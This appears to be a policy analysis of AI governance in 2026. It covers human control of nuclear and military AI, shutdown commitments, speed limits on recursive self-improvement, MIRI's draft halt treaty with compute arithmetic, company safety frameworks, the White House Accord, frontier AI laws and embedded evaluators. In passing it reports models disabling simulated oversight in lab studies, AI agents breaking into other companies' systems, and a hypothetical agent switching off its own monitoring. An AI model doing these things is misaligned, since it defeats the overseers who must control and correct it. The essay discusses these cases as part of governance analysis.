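After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, both governments' accounts affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the only limit on AI that the two largest AI powers have both put in writing, and it was probably easy to accept because neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine.

The statement covers only the decision itself. If an AI system told a president that 200 missiles were on their way, and the president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still decide, but based on the system's judgement, which nobody had time to check. The statement also isn't a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's command systems to verify it.

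The evidence for the second understanding is weaker. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In its own account, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

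*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Its scope is also unclear, because the article's headlines and summaries refer both to "any military decisions" and to "major" ones. Requiring humans to be "involved" is also weaker than requiring them to be "in control". An officer given 20 minutes to approve a list of 100 targets is involved in the decision but has only 12 seconds for each target. A government accused of breaking the agreement could dispute what it covered or deny having made it.

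### Being able to switch a model off

In Paris, developers committed to "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", according to the copy published by the Government of the Netherlands. The commitment covers training and internal use, so it applies well before a model is released. This is useful because some of the incidents of summer 2026 began in developers' own tests.

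The developers promised to have mechanisms such as "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" but did not say when they would use them. A company with a working off switch could see an agent break into a hospital's network, leave the agent running, and still keep this promise. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether a company that can only restrict a model has done enough.

The words "within their control" exclude downloaded copies of open-weight models, stolen weights, and any model that has copied itself to someone else's computer. People would most need to shut the model down in that last case, but the developer may no longer be able to.

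A developer running a model on its own servers can stop the running programs, cancel the passwords that the model's agents use, and disconnect the computers. None of these steps should depend on the model's cooperation, because models in laboratory studies have disabled simulated oversight. Stopping the model may not undo what it has already started. For example, if an agent has scheduled a program to run at midnight on a customer's machine, the program will run even if the agent no longer exists.

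A full shutdown can also do harm. If several hundred hospitals use the model to calculate drug doses, they all lose it at once. Managers who know this will hesitate to shut it down, which is a good reason to build milder steps, such as cutting off a model's internet access while it continues to answer questions. It is also a good reason to rehearse shutdowns. The Paris text does not require drills, but a regulator could ask a developer to shut down a model in a drill once a year and record how long it took.

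### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

Developers increasingly use their models to build the next ones. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, and that the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. If AI systems come to improve their successors with little human help, each generation can speed up the next, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. People concerned about loss of control worry that models could become more capable while testers have less and less time with each one.

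On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The tools would make a slowdown possible without committing anyone to one.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down now, because progress had sped up drastically since about the summer and OpenAI's agents had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries would agree on standards and limits on the speed of development, and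 those countries would then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) turned this into a five-part outline for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic will start with a 14-day wait, which could grow.

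A fixed wait between models slows development proportionally more as development gets faster. Suppose a developer takes 180 days to build each much stronger model with the help of the previous one. A 60-day wait makes that 240 days, so the developer completes three generations in two years instead of four. If AI then cuts the building time to 30 days, the developer could complete 12 generations a year without the wait but only four with it. No matter how fast building became, the developer could complete at most six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day wait.

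The real slowdown would be smaller, because engineers could keep using the older model to work on its successor during the wait. A developer could also avoid the wait by producing a series of models, each only slightly stronger than the last. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had gone through a wait.

Aguirre wants governments to halt recursive self-improvement altogether, but a ban would have to define what counts. If Claude corrects an error in the software that trains the next Claude, it has helped improve its successor, so a strict ban would outlaw the way Anthropic works now. A looser ban might cover only changes that no human has reviewed, but an engineer can approve many changes without reading them.

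### Calls for a general halt

More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and the public supported it.

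Anthropic's position on a pause is less clear than some headlines suggest. Fortune described the company in June as urging an industry-wide pause. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a narrower aim, to "help build systems that a credible slowdown or pause would require". By November, Amodei was calling a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a Council on Foreign Relations article on the June proposal, argues that the company understated both the risks and the "extraordinary barriers" to controlling the technology.

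The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty with a commentary on each article. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training would produce such an AI, so the treaty would stop development well before that point.

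### What the draft treaty would forbid

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, and each could veto its decisions. The council could later admit other members. A technical body under the council would approve training, keep the registers and adjust the limits, which are set in FLOP of training compute.

| Training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed |
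| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The cap of 10^24 is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, and exceeding those thresholds only triggers duties such as testing and reporting. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the cap by mid-2025. People could keep running those models, and the technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests.

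*Registration.* Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips but might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

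The draft restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. The technical body would classify each restricted activity as either controlled, meaning that governments monitor it, or prohibited. Countries could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is feasible here because only about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies.

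Countries would first try to enforce the agreement through diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence could sabotage the project or destroy the hardware by military force, and the other parties would agree in advance not to retaliate. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters, and others could still attack a later project.

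Scher and colleagues say there is no political will for this yet, so they sketch one possible route in six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly accounts of their most consequential systems, and announce large training runs in advance.
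3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Countries use the time to work on making superintelligence safe and on its social effects.
6. They build it under joint supervision.

The US–China incident channel of September 2026 would belong to stage two. The two governments have not made the stage-one promise about cyberattacks or agreed to announce training runs to each other.

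The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and there are strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous models. Any further development would take place in a project that all countries could monitor.

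The first condition is hard to meet under a halt. Researchers would build their record on models below the cap, and sceptics could always reply that stronger models might behave differently. The exception for safety tests would help only if officials allowed fairly large experiments. Any Council member could also block a loosening of the cap, and a country that was behind in AI might prefer never to lift it.

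### How long 16 chips would take

The rules on training and on registration have to fit together. If a small unregistered cluster could quickly reach the cap, the register would be of little use. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips calculate at low (8-bit) precision and achieve half their maximum speed. An H100 then performs about 989 trillion operations a second, so the largest unregistered cluster performs

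16 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

and needs

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds

to reach the cap, which is about two years. It would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 in 7.3 days. A commercial cluster of 10,000 chips running at half that speed per chip would pass the cap in about two and a half days.

Two years is long enough for someone to notice the project, for an employee to report it, or for the owner to give up. Faster chips would not shorten that time, because the limit applies to the cluster's total computing capacity, not the number of chips. The two rules therefore work well together for new models.

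They work less well for existing models. The same cluster would reach the limit on further training, 10^23 FLOP, in 73 days, so someone with half a million dollars of chips and an openly published model could break the limit without having to register. The technical body could lower the register's threshold to eight chips. This would double the time needed to reach the limit, but inspectors would have many more clusters to find.

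An owner could also try to evade the rules by combining clusters. Ten clusters, costing about $5 million in total, could reach the cap in 73 days if their owner found a way to train one model across all of them. The draft forbids linking clusters to avoid registration and restricts research on this kind of training, but an owner might try it anyway.

The calculation also explains the unpopular limits on research, because a cap without them would slow development but not halt it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After one year, the 16 chips would need eight months to train a model as capable as today's 10^24-FLOP model. After two years they would need 81 days, and after three years 27 days.

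The draft's focus on training is now dated. Scher and colleagues chose it because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. They warned that once models could do substantial AI research, a treaty would have to control their use as well. Less than a year later, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. A government that adopted the draft today would probably need to monitor what existing models were doing, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

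### Does a pause buy safety or only time?

Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023, when campaigners first called for one, would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Researchers could have learned little about these dangers by studying them. He thinks current models are so informative that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

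Scher and colleagues think that even five years might be too short and that the world should be prepared to wait decades. They also doubt that AI systems can do the research quickly, because early systems may not be good enough and better ones may not be trustworthy.

Amodei's argument supports a longer halt more strongly than he seems to intend. If researchers can still learn so much from current models, developers don't need to build stronger ones to make progress on safety. His main reasons for continuing are instead the benefits of AI and the danger that an authoritarian state will get ahead.

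A delay makes AI safer only if people use the time well. A 60-day wait does not improve safety if the company spends it preparing its marketing. A law could require the company to complete specific work before the wait ends, such as having outsiders make a set number of attempts to get the model to escape its test environment. The law could also extend the wait if they succeeded.

### Who gains if one side stops

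Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

Repeated waits can quickly use up a developer's lead. If each wait delays a developer by the full 90 days, a six-month lead is gone after two generations, whereas with Anthropic's 14-day wait it would last for 13. This probably explains why Anthropic could adopt the short wait by itself but wants the longer one to apply to everyone. Amodei also wants to keep American export controls on chips, which would protect the lead during a slowdown. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why they should help slow the race on those terms.

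Scher and colleagues reply that nobody gains by winning a race to a technology that kills everyone. This is a strong argument for leaders who believe AI is that dangerous. The paper cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. But such figures are opinions, and Trump has called the fear of extinction a hoax. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary would expect to gain from breaking the treaty.

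Companies have the same problem. One sceptic told Scientific American in June that, leaving China aside, "Elon Musk would never slow down". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that by September Musk had responded favourably to Amodei's plan. Musk gave up nothing by responding this way, so his response is weak evidence of what he would do if a slowdown meant losing customers.

The draft treaty relies on force to deal with cheating, which is itself dangerous. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre on the basis of faulty intelligence, China would be unlikely to accept the strike calmly just because of a promise in a treaty. The Executive Council would review the strike afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States could probably block a finding against itself. Either country could also veto a surprise inspection on its own territory.

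### The jump when a pause ends

If a pause forbids only training, chip factories can keep working and training methods can keep improving. Suppose a leading developer's computing power and the efficiency of its methods each triple every year. After a two-year pause, both would be nine times greater, so the developer's first new model could use the equivalent of 81 times as much computation as its last. Without the pause, it would have built several models in between, and people could have learned from the faults of each.

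A 90-day wait creates the same problem on a much smaller scale, with a jump of about 1.7 times. This is an argument for several short waits over one long pause.

If countries obeyed the draft treaty's research limits, the limits would remove much of the gain from better methods. The Executive Council could also limit chip production, but the stock of chips would probably keep growing because companies would still want them to run existing models. Governments could avoid most of the jump in AI capabilities by raising the cap on training in small steps and testing after each one, but developers with idle chips would press them to go faster.

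### What a halt would cost, and who would run it

Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If that is even partly right, each year of delay would lead to many preventable deaths. Scher and colleagues would keep existing models and encourage specialised research in fields such as drug discovery, materials and climate modelling. Their halt would therefore preserve some of AI's benefits, but far fewer if the best tool for finding new drugs turned out to be a general-purpose model above the cap. The economic losses are also hard to avoid, since investors have paid for data centres expecting much stronger models.

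Critics also fear that a halt would concentrate power. Under the draft, a French or Indian company would need approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector to train a medium-sized model. Governments would track researchers, interview them and punish forbidden work, and an authoritarian government could easily use those powers for other purposes. Scher and colleagues accept that this could happen but think the present course is worse, because the first superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is 50 years away, countries would accept the surveillance long before they gained anything from it.

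Critics of the milder proposals object instead that they serve the AI companies' own interests. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Scientific American reported in June that sceptics saw Anthropic's warnings as business strategy, since the company had just filed to sell shares to the public. A leading company can benefit when everyone slows down together, because its rivals find it harder to overtake.

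Amodei can reply that Anthropic has already accepted embedded evaluators, a wait and a six-week delay that its rivals have not had to match. These sacrifices count against the idea that the warnings are only a sales pitch, but they don't settle who should set the pace of development. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under the guidance of the leading company. A law could meet that objection by having a public regulator decide how long each wait lasts.

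## Turning a promise into duties at home

A declaration on AI signed by governments takes effect inside a data centre only when someone with authority over it acts. The company that runs the data centre can write the promise into its own rules, its government can persuade it to sign an agreement, or a legislature can pass a law. A company can adopt a rule quickly and drop it just as quickly. A law takes years to pass, but prosecutors or regulators can enforce it.

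### Company rules after Seoul

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. By March 2025, twelve of the 20 signatories had done so: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. xAI labelled its document a draft and promised a revised version within three months, but published it after about six. The eight signatories that had not published frameworks were 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu AI. The total was still twelve in December 2025.

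The 60% figure gives every company equal weight, but some missing frameworks matter more than others. Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before it signed, so its missing framework hardly matters. The lack of frameworks from Mistral and Zhipu matters a good deal because they build some of the strongest models outside the leading American companies. Mistral has since signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires it to give regulators a framework for any model with systemic risk, though it need not publish the whole document.

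Publishing a framework is also a low bar. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, December 2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that followed the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so even the leader could have improved a lot by copying the others. Hardly any company gave a numerical limit on acceptable risk or said which capabilities would make it pause development.

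SaferAI scored companies' documents, but a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also covers conduct. For the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. SaferAI's percentages, which came from a different method, are no more favourable, though a sceptic might still discount the institute's grades because it campaigns for much stricter rules.

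A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is to judge companies' conduct against the Seoul text. Google made the model available in March 2025 and published its first safety document about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promise to be open about testing. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The critics had a fair point about the purpose of the promise, but their case was weaker on its wording, because the text obliges companies to publish information on risks and explain the role of outsiders in testing but sets no deadline for each model.

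### When a company rewrites its framework

Several companies have since revised their frameworks. Google DeepMind mostly made its framework stricter in September 2025. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended some safety reviews to models it uses widely inside the company. In April 2025, OpenAI defined its High and Critical levels more clearly, but it also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones.

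Anthropic made the most disputed change. In February 2026 it dropped its 2023 promise that, whatever its rivals did, it would not train or release models beyond certain capability levels without matching safeguards. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would help nobody. The company also argued that the least careful developers would set the pace if it paused, that a single company could not provide some of the strongest safeguards on its own, and that governments had not passed the rules it had once expected.

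Anthropic replaced the old promise with a policy that separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also committed to publishing regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Time reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it thought it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic's argument has some force. If its lead is a few months, a long pause might only change which company builds the dangerous model. But the new condition makes a pause easier to avoid, because a company in a close race can always doubt that it leads. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told Time that the change suggested that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. Painter also worried that danger could grow gradually, without any single moment setting off an alarm. In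 November, more than a thousand people signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited the removal of the promise, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

The change is also hard to reconcile with the promise Anthropic and the other signatories made in Seoul to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. That promise made no exception for a company whose rivals were moving ahead. Anthropic could correctly reply that it sets its own thresholds, but this means the promise does little to restrain a company that has changed its mind. Anthropic has since delayed models when no rule required it to, but a hospital or a foreign government planning for next year can't rely on the company doing so again.

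### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed a one-page text called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here is the administration's name for AI in general.

*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the text. The idea came from a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at the state dinner for Xi Jinping, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed.

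*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists the four safeguards a signatory should have. It should have internal controls that track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check that the models meet safety requirements, and block cyberattacks by the models. A dedicated team should run those controls, an outside auditor should verify that they work, and an independent board committee should read the auditor's reports and oversee any fixes.

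The signatories left out dates. On 3 December, they agreed some with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for the technical controls.
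- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place.
- Also by 31 January, *aim* to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

A company that aims to hold a meeting but fails to do so has not broken its commitment. The companies did not agree on a deadline for the auditors, so a company could sign a contract on 30 December and receive its first report in 2028. Because the minimum standards are "internal", each company could write its own.

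The auditor's task is also less clear than it was in September. Under the Accord, auditors check whether a company's controls work. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, their task is to "monitor model safety". Suppose a company's control is a filter that must block 95% of requests for help with a pathogen. An auditor checking controls would confirm that it blocks 95%, while one monitoring safety would have to judge whether letting 5% through is acceptable. Companies have so far made that judgment themselves.

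The Accord is one of several voluntary arrangements. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Microsoft therefore has a testing agreement even though it is outside the Accord. The June executive order then led to a scheme for early government access to certain frontier models.

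The task force might turn some of this into policy. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI. If the 120 days began that day, they end on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last of the companies' deadlines. The task force has asked the president's science advisers to assess risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

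### What the critics want added

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and safety advocates replied that this is not the same as enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The Accord's text includes no consequences for a company that ignores it. Basu (2026) summed up the terms for the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

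Academics quoted by the Associated Press disagreed about how much that matters (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The engineer Shri Narayanan saw a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including on safety. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at Narayanan's university, was sceptical of relying on self-policing so soon after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Alex Pascal, who directs a research centre on the internet and society, wanted legal liability, regulation and changes to the race between developers.

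Another complaint concerns secrecy. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates of AI policy asked Trump on 9 September to publish the voluntary framework behind the June order. They did not object to its being voluntary. The Accord is at least public, but outsiders cannot read the framework, so they cannot judge whether a company or an official has followed it.

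The libertarian Cato Institute is friendlier to the approach. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes a voluntary White House text, apparently the Accord under another title, as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says other questions remain unanswered. The best argument for starting with a voluntary agreement is speed. Congress has argued about AI for years without passing a general safety law, while six companies agreed to hire auditors within three months. The signatories also wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Legislators could then copy the steps that had worked.

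The Accord may also have consequences not stated in its text. Under American consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives the public about its practices, which might include falsely announcing that an auditor had approved a model.

The board committee could matter more. In 2019, the Supreme Court of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused three deaths from listeria. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. If an AI developer's directors received a written warning from an auditor and did nothing, they would find it much harder to plead ignorance in such a case. But these lawsuits mainly protect shareholders and depend on harm that has already cost the company money, so they are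 a poor substitute for a regulator.

### What the laws require

Legislators have gone further than the Accord in the EU and three American states, while China and South Korea have taken quite different approaches.

| Law | Main duties for frontier developers | Supervisor | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also order a model's withdrawal | Duties Aug 2025; enforcement powers Aug 2026 |
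| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 Jan 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Register, publish a framework, report incidents | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 Jan 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California's, with a yearly independent audit from 2028 | State authorities | Civil penalties | 1 Jan 2027 |
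| China's generative AI measures | Pass a security assessment and register before offering certain services to the public | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws | 15 Aug 2023 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Assess and reduce risks throughout the life of the largest models | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won, about $20,000 | 22 Jan 2026, with at least a year's grace on fines |

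The European Commission has the strongest powers over frontier models. Its AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can require access through the developer's servers or to the source code. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce a risk or, in a serious case, to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined for that alone.

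These powers apply whether or not a company has promised anything. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice in 2025, but it has the same legal duties as the companies that signed and must find its own way to show that it meets them. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office has had the power to fine since August 2026, but no fine on a frontier developer had become public by early December. That is weak evidence of leniency, because before fining a developer the Office has to send it requests, possibly run an evaluation, and give it a hearing. The lack of public fines may also reflect the small size of the unit that evaluates models. The Office had told signatories of the Code that in the first year it would work with those trying to comply, so outsiders will learn more in 2027 about how willing it is to enforce the rules.

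California's SB 53 connects most directly to the Seoul commitments. A large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework and comply with it. The developer chooses most of the content, but the attorney general can sue if it doesn't follow its own framework. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

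The first public dispute over this duty came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with high cyber capability, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Companies can avoid such disputes by writing vaguer commitments, so SB 53 could lead them to follow their frameworks more reliably but promise less in them.

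New York has opened registration for developers before its law takes effect in January, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The federal government could block all three laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them.

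A fine with a fixed maximum is a smaller burden for a large company than for a small one. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, or about $2.3 million an hour, California's maximum for one violation equals 26 minutes of revenue, the Korean maximum about half a minute, and the European maximum of $600 million eleven days. If delaying a dangerous model to fix it cost this developer a week's revenue, about $385 million, only the maximum European fine would exceed the cost of complying. The American laws have more effect than this comparison suggests, because fines for multiple violations can add up and a public lawsuit can scare off customers before any judgment, but they still depend heavily on companies caring about their reputation.

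Chinese officials can stop a public AI service before it starts, a power their Western counterparts lack. Under the 2023 measures, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register the chatbot before launching it. But the assessments deal largely with political content, discrimination, privacy and intellectual property, and the measures exempt research and systems not offered to the Chinese public, so a laboratory in Shanghai could use a dangerous model internally without being covered. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, adds a general commitment to strengthen the assessment and oversight of AI risks but specifies no tests.

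South Korea's parliament chose broad duties and light penalties. The safety duties apply only to models trained with more compute than the threshold California uses, so they cover very few models. A company can be fined over safety mainly if it disobeys an order to correct a breach. The law lets a Korean minister who co-hosted the Seoul summit show that the country took it seriously, without driving away Korean developers.

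### Auditors and resident evaluators

The effectiveness of a law or agreement depends on how much someone knows about what happens inside the company. A yearly audit gives a regular, comparable account of whether a developer followed its procedures, but it comes late. If a developer releases a new model every two months, each audit covers six models, and the average fault is six months old by the time of the audit.

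Auditors also depend on the companies that hire them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other work. It approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and created a public body to inspect the auditors. The Accord has no equivalent of either measure. AI auditing is also far younger than accounting, so two competent auditors could apply different standards to the same model.

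In autumn 2026, two developers began to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what the METR staff publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

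OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. On paper, Anthropic gives one evaluator broader access, while OpenAI gives narrower access to several, who may notice different things. Only a critical report will show which set of publication rights is stronger in practice.

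A resident evaluator can investigate an incident sooner than a yearly auditor can. If an agent switches off its own monitoring, for example, staff will discuss it in internal messages that day. An evaluator who can read those messages can ask questions while the logs still exist and before the company has settled on an explanation. An auditor who arrives months later sees only that explanation.

Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and could decline to renew the arrangement, whereas bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot ask them to leave. Working on site also does not guarantee that anyone will notice a problem. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office while American regulators had dozens of examiners stationed at the bank.

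### What METR could and could not establish at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how this kind of scrutiny has developed. In October 2025, Anthropic published its first report on the danger from its own models, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). In it, the company's researchers put the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released the report with one review by the researchers' colleagues and another by METR.

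METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of the next report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, and published its reviews of two successive versions in March. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models did not pose a catastrophic risk by automating AI research, and again published both the original review and the updated one. Readers can therefore see what the evaluators thought before the company responded.

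METR also ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger from AI agents that developers use internally. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. Such a statement is useful from any evaluator who must accept redactions, because the public at least learns whether the missing passages would have changed the conclusions.

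In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering the period up to mid-July, in which it raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In a review of that part of the report, published on 20 October, METR agreed with the rating as a best guess. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its training of the models to behave well.

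The distinction affects how long the conclusion will hold. A stronger model with the same training might also be safe if good training kept the risk low. But if the risk is low because the models are weak, every gain in capability reduces the margin of safety, and a review of July's models is of little use in judging those of the following spring.

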